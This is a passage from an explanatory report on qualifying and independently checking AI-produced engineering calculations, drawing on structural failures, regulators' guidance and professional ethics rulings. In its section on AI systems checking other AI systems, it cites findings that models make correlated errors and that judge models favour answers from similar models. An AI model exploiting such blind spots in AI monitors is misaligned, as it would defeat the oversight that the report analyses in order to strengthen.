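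AI models fit poorly into this system. Part 21 starts from a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents. If an agent gets one building in ten wrong and nobody specified how often it should be right, it is hard to identify a deviation. The maker of a general-purpose model probably has no duty to report. A nuclear firm that accepts an ordinary commercial product for safety-related use takes on that duty. The firm would have to write the missing specification itself and find out about the model's faults without much help from the maker.

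### NASA's standard, applied to Sleipner A

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the investigation into the loss of Columbia. NASA issued the first full version in 2008, although five of its ten centers had objected, according to NASA (2010). The current version has 43 requirements, but a project must follow them only if its own directives require it.

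NASA first assesses how much depends on the model by combining the consequences of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. Influence is highest when there are no measurements of the real system or a similar one, and no other model. For Sleipner A, the influence would have been one level lower, because similar platforms were already standing in the sea.

Assessors then give the model a level from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 on each of eleven factors. Five factors cover the model's development and six cover its use. The model must meet every condition of a level to reach it. When engineers build a model with a commercial package, the assessment covers both the package and the model, so NASTRAN's good reputation would not have been enough for the Sleipner A model.

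On the published accounts of the accident, the levels for the platform's global analysis might have been roughly these:

| Factor | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to build the model | 3 | Dimensions and materials came from the design |
| Verification | 1 | Established program, but nobody compared the wall shear with half the load |
| Validation | 1 | Sensible concept, but no reported comparison with measured wall forces |
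| Review of the model | 0 | Reviewers discussed the shape of the elements, not whether the forces were right |
| Management of development | 2 | Formal quality assurance |
| Fit with earlier uses | 2 | Similar platforms, but a different mesh and a new team |
| Input data | 3 | Water pressure follows from depth |
| Uncertainty | 0 | No reported estimate of error in the shear |
| Sensitivity | 0 | Nobody appears to have tested how the shear changed with the mesh |
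| Review of the results | 0 | The independent reviewer saw only selected documents |
| Management of use | 2 | Formal quality assurance |

The model gets zeros for review, even though several specialists examined it, because even level 1 requires a review to cover the model's data, verification and validation. Averaging the eleven levels would let good paperwork make up for a missing equilibrium check, and NASA advises against combining them.

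This exercise is easier in hindsight. In 1988 the team might well have given itself a 2 or 3 for verification, because its handbook allowed the skewed elements. The scale records how rigorous the work behind a result was, and NASA's 2010 presentation warns that it does not measure credibility. It would still have been useful at Sleipner, because anyone claiming a 3 for verification would have had to produce evidence, and the obvious evidence was a comparison that would have exposed the error.

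### What an AI system can and cannot show

NASA (2026) extended this approach to AI in a handbook on applying the standard. A surrogate model that supports a critical decision gets the same assessment as any other model. Its developers should show that they had enough training data, that the data included abnormal conditions, and that the model had not learned coincidental patterns. The surrogate trained only on short columns would fail the second check, because none of the columns in its training data buckled.

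The handbook places chatbots largely outside the standard because they do not predict how a physical system will respond. But if an AI system produces inputs for a simulation, the assessment still has to consider the AI system's effect on the result. This can be difficult because even makers of "open" models often publish only the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and not the training data.

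Because the output varies, testers need to run each test case many times instead of once, which makes testing more expensive but still possible. The statistical rule applied earlier to the Therac-25 requires about 3,000 runs without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 19 cents a building, 3,000 runs of the frame agents would cost about $570. Finding 3,000 varied briefs for which somebody already knows the right model would cost more. The agents would fail this test early, since about one run in ten was wrong.

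Updates are a more serious obstacle. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work if its version, requirements, level and operating environment are all the same. If the tool changes, the team has to analyse which parts of the old evidence still hold. Programmers can often trace a change in conventional software to the functions it affects. But retraining a language model can alter its answer to any question, so it is hard to justify keeping any of the old evidence without repeating the tests.

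An unlimited range of uses is easier to deal with, because the office can limit it. Nobody can test an agent on every structure that an engineer might describe in English. But an office could approve an agent only for rectangular frames of up to seven storeys under static loads, which is roughly what Geng and colleagues tested, and have ordinary code reject any other request.

### Freezing, restricting or distrusting the AI

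A firm could freeze one version of a model and qualify that version. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model, such as those behind the frame agents, indefinitely, but if the model runs on the maker's computers, the firm depends on the maker continuing to offer the old version. The instructions and templates around the model have to stay fixed too, since a new sentence in a prompt can change the result. Freezing a model also preserves its faults, and the firm gives up improvements that may be large.

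This works best for surrogate models. After training, a typical surrogate gives the same output for the same input, and its inputs are numbers with limits that a program can enforce. An agent that reads free text can give different outputs for the same input, even when its version is fixed, and its inputs have no numerical limits to enforce.

Another response is to let the AI operate only tools that the firm has already qualified. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) proposes this for chemical plants. Agents suggest a change, conventional software does the calculations and checks, and an engineer authorises the result. Some checks are simple, such as whether a valve on a diagram also appears in the instrument list. Others cover energy balances, pressure limits and safe distances. If a check finds that a pipe crosses a walkway, the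 agent reroutes the pipe and the check runs again.

Demeyer founded a company that develops software for this kind of work, but the article acknowledges the risks. An error in a shared check could spread to many designs, and a team can't withdraw a badly specified vessel the way it can withdraw a faulty software release. The main limitation is that qualifying a solver does very little to ensure that an agent gives it the right model, as the wrong models in Qin and colleagues' tests showed.

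The third response is to treat everything an AI produces as unqualified and check it all. This needs no evidence about the model, so updates and variation cause no difficulty, and it is the safest choice for an office with few calculations. But EASA's exemption is for output that somebody has verified "fully and independently", and adding up the loads in nine minutes does not meet that standard.

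For most offices, the best approach seems to be for the AI to run established solvers, fixed code to test whatever it can, and people to check the assumptions that the code cannot test. Aviation's table of tool qualification levels (TQLs) can help offices decide where to spend their effort on qualification. For level A software, the most critical kind, a tool that could introduce an error needs TQL-1, the strictest level, but one that could only miss an error needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. Qualifying a short program that compares loads with support forces should therefore take much less work than qualifying the agent that wrote the model.

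### What regulators had decided by late 2026

Aviation has detailed proposals, mostly for AI that is on board an aircraft or helps to operate one. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In June EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers systems operating with no person present, and took comments until August. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* treats tools as a separate strand of work. The principle in EASA's September paper is clear, but the paper does not give engineers a list of tests to run.

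The industry's own standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, but ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gives a publication date of the end of the year. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, also points to a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may be more useful to design offices than the aviation documents.

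The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has told its staff not to cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, according to AIN's *FAA sets interim AI policy agency personnel* (2025). The policy restricts FAA staff, not the companies that apply to the agency.

Nuclear developers are already using AI to draft safety documents. NRIC's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), a white paper on how to evaluate such drafts, reports that recent major licensing efforts took hundreds of thousands of staff hours. Rear, Rizk and colleagues followed it with a case study at Idaho National Laboratory, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* describes another demonstration, in which a team used AI to convert a safety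 analysis written for the department into licensing documents for the NRC.

Converting a document is a much smaller task than calculating whether a reactor is safe, but the Edinburgh hospital shows the harm one wrongly copied number can do. The department's team seems aware of this risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* lists a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies as a near-term priority. The team also wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing.

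The NRC does not appear to have a special rule for AI-drafted safety documents. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* deals with the agency's own use of AI. The ordinary rules therefore apply, and they require an applicant's information to be complete and accurate in all material respects, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

The China Classification Society similarly approved only the AI-designed floating wind foundation, not the system that produced it, so the system's next design will need its own review.

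### Does the EU AI Act cover engineering design tools?

The EU's AI Act mostly does not cover AI tools that engineers use for calculations. Its heaviest duties, including risk management, record keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be, or to be a safety component of, a regulated product of certain kinds that needs an outside assessment. The second is to have a use on a list that includes recruitment, policing and safety components in the operation of road traffic and electricity supply.

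The Act classifies systems by product and use, and structural design is not on the list. An agent that sizes the beams of a bridge could make mistakes that kill people, but it is not a component of the bridge and does not operate the traffic on it. The Act also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, however customers use them. These cover matters such as documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks, so an engineer would not learn from them how often a model leaves out a load.

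In aviation, the Act works through EASA's own rules, which have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Radiotherapy is the clearest exception among the cases described earlier. In Europe, a treatment planning program is a medical device. If it used AI to calculate doses, it would generally need an outside assessment and count as high-risk, unlike a program that used AI to calculate the concrete walls around the treatment room.

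## What independent checking catches and what it misses

An office that cannot qualify an AI tool needs somebody to check the tool's output fully and independently. Engineers already check important structures this way, but the rules differ by country. Some of these checks have failed. A pedestrian bridge collapsed in Miami in 2018 after an outside firm had certified its design, and private agencies and local governments in Japan approved dozens of buildings with falsified earthquake calculations.

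### Three checking regimes

For British highway structures, the designer and the road authority agree on a check category from 0 to 3. For the simplest structures, another engineer in the designer's own team may do the check. In a Category 3 check, a separate organisation analyses the structure without using the designer's calculations. Britain tightened its checking after several steel box girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970. Most ordinary buildings have no equivalent system of checks.

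In Germany, a checking engineer, or *Prüfingenieur*, examines the calculations and drawings for larger and more complicated buildings. The state approves these engineers individually, after about ten years of relevant experience. An official scale usually sets their fees, so they can't win work by offering a cheaper check.

The United States has no national system of independent checking. New York's building code generally requires an outside review of the structural design only for buildings taller than 600 feet (183 metres) or with more than 1 million square feet of floor area (Brand, 2026, *NYC officials order structural review at building next to buckled Midtown highrise*).

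| | British Category 3 | German checking engineer | New York peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | Complexity, or a span above 50 metres | Size and complexity | Height or floor area |
| Who picks the checker | Designer proposes, road authority agrees | Building authority, or the owner in some states | Owner |
| Calculations | Separate analysis of the structure | Detailed check, often with separate calculations | Separate calculations for a sample of parts |
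| Visits to the site | Not part of the check | Usually | Not part of the review |

### Columns that buckled below the threshold

On 7 July 2026 two steel columns buckled in the former Pfizer headquarters in Manhattan, which a developer was converting into apartments. Firefighters found sagging floors between the 21st and 26th storeys (Kovac and Sharma, 2026, *Why are the steel beams inside a Manhattan skyscraper buckling?*), and the city evacuated the surrounding blocks.

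The building was about 430 feet tall and had 667,000 square feet of floor space, so the city did not require a peer review. The building next door, part of the same conversion scheme, had another 547,496 square feet. Together they would have exceeded the area threshold, but the city applies it to each building separately. Several engineers told Brand that the city should consider requiring more reviews, especially where developers add floors to existing structures. Size is a poor guide to the risk of adding floors, because a fairly small extension can overload old columns.

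But a design review might not have prevented this failure. The plans called for steel plates that would turn the I-shaped columns into closed boxes. The project's structural engineers say nobody installed the plates on three floors, including the one where the columns failed. Two outside engineers who compared photographs with the drawings reached a similar conclusion, according to The Real Deal's *Engineers blame lack of steel reinforcement on Pfizer HQ structural failure* (2026). The city's August report did not explain the buckling, as Brand (2026) noted in *Safety blitz finds lapses at 19 NYC jobsites*.

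If the plates were missing, someone had to notice that on site. The Real Deal's *Pfizer building inspector, subcontractor’s violations face scrutiny as probes proceed* (2026) reports that a private inspection firm had certified bolting, welding and the stability of other alterations there. Engineering News-Record's *Structural Engineer Claims Reinforcement Was Never Installed on Troubled NYC Tower* reports that after the failure, the city made the owner hire a second inspection agency and another engineering firm to investigate. German checking engineers often inspect the work themselves, for example to see the reinforcement before concrete covers it.

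Competent checkers may also disagree. In November 2026 a three-storey apartment building in Brooklyn collapsed beside an excavation, killing eight people. The city had given the excavation plans a full examination. The plans required only a 45-degree slope cut into the soil on the side next to the building, and steel braces on all the other sides. *Engineers question city-approved plans after Brooklyn building collapse* (Brand, 2026) reports that three structural engineers who looked at the plans were surprised that the city had approved them. A fourth said that such bracing is not always necessary if nobody digs under the foundation. Investigators had not announced a cause, and a union official suggested that the crew might have dug too deep.

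### The Florida International University bridge

The bridge in Miami was a concrete truss, with a single row of sloping members between the deck and a canopy above it. Its 53-metre main span fell onto a busy road on 15 March 2018, five days after a crew had placed it on its piers, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the collapse to errors in the design calculations.

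At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees. The horizontal part of its force acted to slide the joint off the end of the deck. The vertical part pressed the joint down, and the friction helped hold it in place. The builders had cast the deck first and the diagonal on top of it, so the force had to cross the surface where new concrete met old.

The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, used a horizontal force of about 4,400 kilonewtons. After the collapse, federal highway engineers built four separate models, which gave about 8,200. FIGG's figure was 46 percent too low, almost the same error as at Sleipner A. One of FIGG's own models had given about 8,900, and NTSB investigators could not determine why the firm had not used it.

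FIGG also overestimated the strength of the joint by about 20 percent. The bridge's weight helps to hold the joint, so a cautious designer multiplies that weight by 0.90 when calculating the joint's strength. FIGG multiplied it by 1.25 and also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. A joint that only just passed with both errors would have had a real strength of about 3,700 kilonewtons (4,400 / 1.2), 45 percent of what it needed.

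An engineer could have estimated the force by hand. The span weighed about 8,450 kilonewtons, and each end carried half. The code's factor of 1.25 is correct here, because the weight is now the load. A diagonal at 32 degrees pushes sideways 1/tan 32°, or 1.6, times as hard as it pushes down. The horizontal force is therefore

1.6 × 1.25 × 8,450 / 2 = 8,450 kilonewtons.

This calculation leaves out pedestrians and the part of the weight that reaches the pier without passing through the diagonal, so its agreement with the federal figure to within 4 percent is partly luck. But the result is nearly twice FIGG's value, and the calculation, like wL/2 at Sleipner, relies only on equilibrium.

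### A review without the joints

Florida required a peer review by a firm that had no other role in the project and used different software. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review until the state objected. The engineering firm Louis Berger then offered to do it in ten weeks for $110,000. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000, and Louis Berger agreed to do the same work in seven weeks for $61,000.

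Louis Berger's engineer modelled the bridge in a different finite element program, but only in its finished state, and he examined the forces in the members without checking the joints. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time did not cover it. The contract had not reduced the scope of the check, and Louis Berger sealed a certificate stating that the plans met all the requirements. In 2013 the state had refused to approve the firm for complex concrete bridges, but its website wrongly listed the firm as approved.

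The reviewer's model must have included a force in member 11. Multiplying that force by 0.85, the cosine of 32 degrees, would have given the horizontal force on the joint. The separate firm and software gave little protection because nobody used them to examine the part that failed. The designer also chose the reviewer and negotiated the price, which are weaknesses the German system tries to avoid.

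The joint had cracked on 24 February, when the crew removed the temporary supports. After the span was on its piers, the cracks grew to more than 40 times the width engineers generally accept. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside member 11, which pressed the joint down but pushed it sideways 1.6 times as hard. FIGG regarded the work as a return to an earlier condition rather than a design change, so it did not obtain an independent review. The span collapsed just after the crew had retightened the rods. NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint of such bridges.

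### How Aneha's calculations passed

In November 2005, Japan's construction ministry announced that a structural designer, Hidetsugu Aneha, had falsified earthquake calculations. The number of apartment buildings and hotels reported to be involved later reached 98, according to The Japan Times' *trail to the epicenter of faulty math* (2006).

Japanese designers typically had to assume that a moderate earthquake pushes a building sideways with a force equal to about 20 percent of its weight. Aneha ran the calculations with smaller forces so that columns with too little steel would pass, then combined pages from those runs with pages showing the proper forces.

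Suppose a concrete building weighs 50,000 kilonewtons. The horizontal force at ground level should be

0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 kilonewtons,

and the forces in the ground-floor columns and walls must add up to the same amount. If the designer calculated those forces with half the proper load, they add up to only 5,000. A checker could find the forgery by adding up one column of figures, without rerunning the program.

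Three private certification agencies and five local governments missed the falsification, The Japan Times reported. The government had allowed private agencies to certify designs since 1999, and in the 2004 fiscal year they checked about 420,000. The 122 agencies averaged about 3,400 designs each, or 14 per working day, although many were probably for small houses with simple calculations. A construction official said the agencies' selling point was speed, according to The Japan Times' *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*. The Japan Times Weekly argued that some agencies had put profit before safety, and that some local governments competing with them had lost the expertise to inspect designs.

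Government approval of the programs also made their printouts look reliable. Applicants who used an approved program could leave out parts of the calculation. A checker who trusted the program had little reason to ask whether all the pages came from the same run.

The fraud came to light after eHomes, one of the agencies, audited its own approvals and found that it had repeatedly passed Aneha's forged or flawed figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*. Aneha said that three construction companies had threatened to take their business elsewhere unless he used less steel. The head of one company said he had asked for fewer steel bars, but only within the law. The Japan Times Weekly's *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed* (2008) reports that a court sentenced Aneha to five years in prison for falsifying data on six buildings and lying to parliament.

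The revised law took effect in June 2007. Applicants had to name the responsible architect, and submissions needed a peer review, according to Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry*. In the peer review for larger buildings, a second body examined the structural calculations after the ordinary check. Japan also increased the penalties and later created a separate qualification for structural designers of large buildings. The new checks were slow at first, and in September 2007 builders started 44 percent fewer homes than a year earlier.

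### How many errors checkers find

There is little direct evidence on how many errors a structural design check finds. In a 1976 study at ETH Zurich, Matousek and Schneider examined about 800 cases of structural damage and failure. They judged that the next person in the process could have caught 32 percent of the errors by reading the documents carefully, and that additional checks could have caught another 55 percent. These are estimates of what was possible, made by people who already knew what had gone wrong.

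Radiotherapy has better data because clinics record errors they catch before treatment. *Quality Control Quantification* (Ford et al., 2012) examines 292 potentially serious incidents at two clinics and identifies which routine checks could have detected each one. A physicist's review of the treatment plan could have detected 63 percent, and no other single check could have detected half. Seven checks together could have detected 97 percent.

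A second dose calculation can be better than a measurement at detecting unacceptable radiotherapy plans. *Independent Recalculation Outperforms Traditional Measurement-Based IMRT QA Methods in Detecting Unacceptable Plans* (Kry et al., 2019) used results from 339 tests in which clinics irradiated a plastic head and neck containing dose meters. Recalculating the dose with a separate program was 12 times as sensitive to unacceptable results as the clinics' own measurements. The program used standard data about each type of treatment machine instead of the clinic's data. This probably explains part of its success, because a recalculation from the clinic's own data could have repeated the clinic's mistakes.

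Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63 percent of them, and groups of three found 83 percent. If three people each miss 37 percent and their misses are independent, together they should miss only 0.37³, or 5 percent. The groups missed 17 percent, so some errors are evidently hard for everyone to see.

### When designer and checker make the same mistake

Suppose 5 percent of designs are wrong and an independent checker misses 30 percent of the wrong ones. Then

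5% × 0.30 = 1.5%

of designs are wrong and still get through. Now suppose that half of the errors are common-cause errors, which the designer and checker share and the checker never sees. Of the designs, 2.5 percent contain a shared error and all of these get through. The other 2.5 percent contain an ordinary error, and 30 percent of those get through as well:

2.5% + 2.5% × 0.30 = 3.25%.

The table extends the calculation to several checkers who all share the same half of the errors.

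| Number of checkers | Wrong designs that get through, no shared errors | Wrong designs that get through, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 3.25% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 2.73% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2.51% |

When checkers are prone to the same errors as the designers, the first checker helps much less and further checkers hardly help. At Sleipner A, a separate firm using the same Norwegian code would have overestimated the strength of the wall even if it had calculated the shear correctly.

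Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and choosing the answer by a vote among the versions. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. They then ran every version on a million test cases.

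Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 test cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 test cases would have had more than one failure.

The difficult parts of the problem led different students to make similar mistakes, although they had not copied from one another. Several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. Others overlooked the same unusual arrangements of points.

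Supporters of the voting method objected that the students were inexperienced and that a commercial project would have developed and tested its software more rigorously. Experience and more rigorous testing could change how often the versions fail together, but they give no reason to assume that versions written by professionals would fail independently. A second version can still be useful, since most failures in the experiment affected only one version and a vote would have corrected them.

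### AI systems that check other AI systems

An AI checker can work through hundreds of calculations without tiring, which could help an office whose reviewers have only minutes for each one. An office could also run five checkers for a few dollars, but the table shows why this may achieve little if the checkers miss the same kinds of errors as the designer.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025)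 also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so an engineering office can't use it to estimate what proportion of errors a designing agent and a checking agent will have in common. The 60 percent figure also can't replace the 50 percent in the worked example, because it counts only cases where both models are wrong. A checking agent may miss an error it would not have made itself, or catch one it would have made.

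Hamdi and colleagues' experiment with finite element code is closer to engineering. Agents' own tests sometimes repeated the mistakes in their code, and separate testers did better. A second model therefore seems worth having, especially one from another company, but an office shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both would be wrong.

The information given to the checking agent may matter as much as which model it is. If the agent sees only the finished analysis model, it cannot detect that the designing agent omitted a load given in the brief. It should start from the brief and the drawings, and work out the loads before it sees the designing agent's figures. The British rule for Category 3 checks follows the same reasoning. An office can test how well the checking works by planting known errors in designs and counting how many the checking agent misses, with a separate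 count for the kinds of errors the designing agent tends to make.

### Equilibrium and the lower-bound theorem

Some checks apply whether a person, a finite element program or an AI agent produced the design. For example, the calculated forces on a structure at rest must balance, and a short program can test this at every joint. Provided a person has confirmed the loads, the program will not miss errors for the same reasons a language model would.

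According to the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, a structure can carry its load if engineers can find a set of internal forces, not necessarily the actual ones, that balances the load and nowhere exceeds the strength of the material. The theorem applies only if the structure does not buckle and the material is ductile, meaning that it can stretch or bend a long way at full strength without breaking.

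If the ends of the 5-metre floor beam are built rigidly into the walls and the total load is still 54 kilonewtons, equilibrium requires the bending moment at either end plus the moment at midspan to equal WL/8, or 33.75 kilonewton-metres. An elastic analysis gives 22.5 at the ends and 11.25 at midspan. A designer could instead provide a strength of 15 at the ends and 18.75 at midspan. These also add up to 33.75, so by the theorem the beam is safe. As the load increases, the ends reach 15 first and start to yield. They keep resisting 15 while the moment at midspan rises to 18.75.

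A checker therefore does not have to reproduce the designer's analysis. Finding a safe set of forces can be difficult, but confirming one takes only additions and comparisons. This is useful when an AI-made model has a wrong stiffness, for example because a column was given a beam's properties. The solver's forces still balance the loads. If the members on the drawings can carry those forces and the theorem's conditions hold, the building is strong enough, although it may sway more than the model predicts.

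### Brittle failure and buckling

The theorem fails if part of the structure breaks instead of yielding. Suppose the ends of the same beam are brittle and snap at 15 kilonewton-metres. They reach that value at 15/22.5, or two thirds, of the full load. Once they have snapped they resist nothing, so midspan has to carry the whole moment for that load, which is

33.75 × 2/3 = 22.5 kilonewton-metres.

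Midspan can carry only 18.75, and the beam collapses at two thirds of its design load. The forces in the designer's calculation balanced and were within the beam's strength at every point, but the beam could not redistribute them.

Concrete without stirrups can have a brittle shear failure, as the wall of Sleipner A did. The joint in the Miami bridge had too little steel across it, and because the bridge had only a single row of members, the load had no other path. To check such parts, a checker needs realistic estimates of the forces and a reliable strength formula, and should look for details, such as stirrups, that make the structure more ductile.

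Buckling violates a different condition of the theorem, that a steel member's strength depends only on its material and cross-section. A slender column's strength also depends on the length between its braces. Once the column buckles, it usually carries less and less load, so it can't hold its share while other members take more. At Hartford, a set of forces could have balanced the snow load and stayed below the yield strength of every bar, and the roof would still have been unsafe.

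A separate buckling analysis can help, but it will also give the wrong answer if its model includes braces that the real structure lacks. For each member in compression, the checker has to find the braces on the drawings and decide whether they can stop the member from moving in any direction. Somebody then has to confirm that the builders installed them.

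## What an engineer's seal certifies when AI did the calculation

In North America, an engineer's seal on a design means that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work. The engineer must therefore have been involved in the design, unlike a checker, who can examine it once it is finished and may see more for not having worked on it. Most of the rules that define responsible charge were written on the assumption that people do the designing.

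### Responsible charge

California's Professional Engineers Act, published by BPELSG, defines responsible charge of a design as independent control and direction of it, "by the use of initiative, skill, and independent judgment". This definition last changed in 1986 and was still current in June 2026, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6703*. The Act also counts creating or modifying computer data for a design as civil engineering, so if an AI agent writes a structural model, a licensed engineer seems to need control of that step too.

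NSPE's *Responsible Charge* is stricter. In this position statement, the US National Society of Professional Engineers expects the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or supervise and control whoever makes them. Someone who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them, with no involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge. Sealing drawings on that basis is often called plan stamping.

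NSPE does not license engineers, so its statement is not law, but some state rules closely resemble it. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024) describes a rule that took effect in North Carolina in May 2024. The engineer must have and use the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress. The engineer must also know the scope and limits of the work, be able to answer questions about the decisions in it, and accept full responsibility. The engineer bears the burden of proving all this from records. Engineers could previously take charge only of their own employees' work, but the new rule also covers subcontractors.

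Oregon's rule is easier to satisfy. Public.Law's *OAR 820-005-0075* lists what an engineer in responsible charge does, such as choosing the method, setting quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. An engineer could do nearly everything on that list for a design an agent produced.

### A design that takes three minutes

Geng and colleagues built frame agents that turn a brief into a model in about three minutes. An engineer who first looks at the finished model has had no chance to direct the work, and by NSPE's definition even a careful review at that point is not enough.

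How much this matters depends on who made the decisions. In those tests, the person who wrote the brief had made most of them, but the agents that analysed Wilke's shelf bracket chose the load and dimensions themselves. An engineer who sealed their report would take responsibility for decisions that no engineer had made.

It is also unclear whether an engineer can supervise an AI agent in the legal sense. The California Act defines a subordinate as a person who assists the engineer. Read literally, this definition makes an agent a tool and leaves every engineering decision to the engineer.

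Tripp reprints ten questions that engineers can use to test whether they are in responsible charge, written in 2016 by Stacey Smith, a former board member. Several are easy to answer when an agent does the work, because the engineer sets the criteria, can demand changes and can reach the agent at any time. Others are harder to answer, such as whether the engineer trained the individuals doing the work, is familiar with their capabilities and methods, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. Although an office may train a graduate for years, very few offices have trained the language model they use.

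The office can deal with the question about time by making the agent stop and wait for approval. An engineer might approve the loads and supports, then the model, then the sizes of the members. If each stop takes 20 minutes, a calculation takes an hour of the engineer's time. The two reviewers described earlier, with 60 hours a week between them, could then take charge of 60 calculations a week, not 400. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on a hospital, but a lot to spend on 400 nearly identical door lintels.

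### NSPE Case 24-2

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) is an opinion on engineers' conduct from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. It concerns an environmental engineer, called Engineer A, who had to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site and write a report on a contaminant in the groundwater there. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired. Engineer A used open-source AI software for both jobs. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it before.

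Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, and sealed it as a draft. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client remarked that the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied with it. The client also found misaligned dimensions in the plans and noticed that they lacked safety features required by local regulations.

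The Board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had entered the client's information into the AI software without permission, and the report lacked the necessary technical citations. For the plans, the Board found that using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had not kept responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans.

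These verdicts are sensible, but the reasoning leaves a gap. In both jobs the AI produced a draft and Engineer A reviewed it afterwards. NSPE's position statement holds that such a review is not enough, but the Board quoted it only when judging the plans and accepted a thorough review for the report. The difference is defensible, since a reader can look up facts about a contaminant, while plans contain design decisions. But the Board did not need to decide the harder case, in which an agent does the whole design and a competent engineer then checks all of it properly. Its advice on using AI suggests that the engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the work begins, as with an intern, then challenge the result and understand it before accepting it.

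The Board's treatment of confidentiality is also too broad. It equated uploading the client's information to an open-source AI interface with making it public. That may be true of some websites, but an office can run open-weight models on its own computers without sending the information to anyone.

The Board concluded that Engineer A had no professional duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, as with other design software. It recommended that engineers consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role. In its discussion, the Board went further, saying that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. A more important reason for disclosure seems to be that a client or checker who knows an AI tool laid out the plans can look for the kinds of omission such tools make.

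### Drafting software and a CD-ROM

The Board built this opinion on two older ones. In Case 90-6, almost 35 years earlier, it considered an engineer who sealed documents made with a computer-aided drafting and design system. The Board approved the practice, whether the engineer had prepared the documents or other engineers had prepared them under the engineer's direction and control. It expected artificial intelligence to follow "soon", and warned that people could use such software as a crutch or a substitute for judgment.

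In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as able to specify, design and cost any construction project at the click of a mouse. The advertisement said, "Never designed a highway before? No problem". The engineer then began offering to design and build facilities despite having no experience of such work, which the Board found unethical.

The drafting system in the first case recorded decisions that engineers had made. The CD-ROM was meant to make such decisions for a buyer who could not judge them. Engineer A's case falls between the two, because Engineer A could have judged the plans but hardly tried. An agent that designs a whole building functions more like the CD-ROM than the drafting system, even if the engineer using it is fully competent. A useful question from Case 98-3 is whether the engineer could have done the design without the software.

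### What the licensing bodies ask for

NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers the following January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The covering letter says the statement is not part of Idaho's law or rules.

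Three other regulators have published guidance on AI. North Carolina's licensing board applied the state's rule on responsible charge to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Alberta's regulator, APEGA, issued *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), and Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, issued *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

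| | NCEES | North Carolina | Alberta | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
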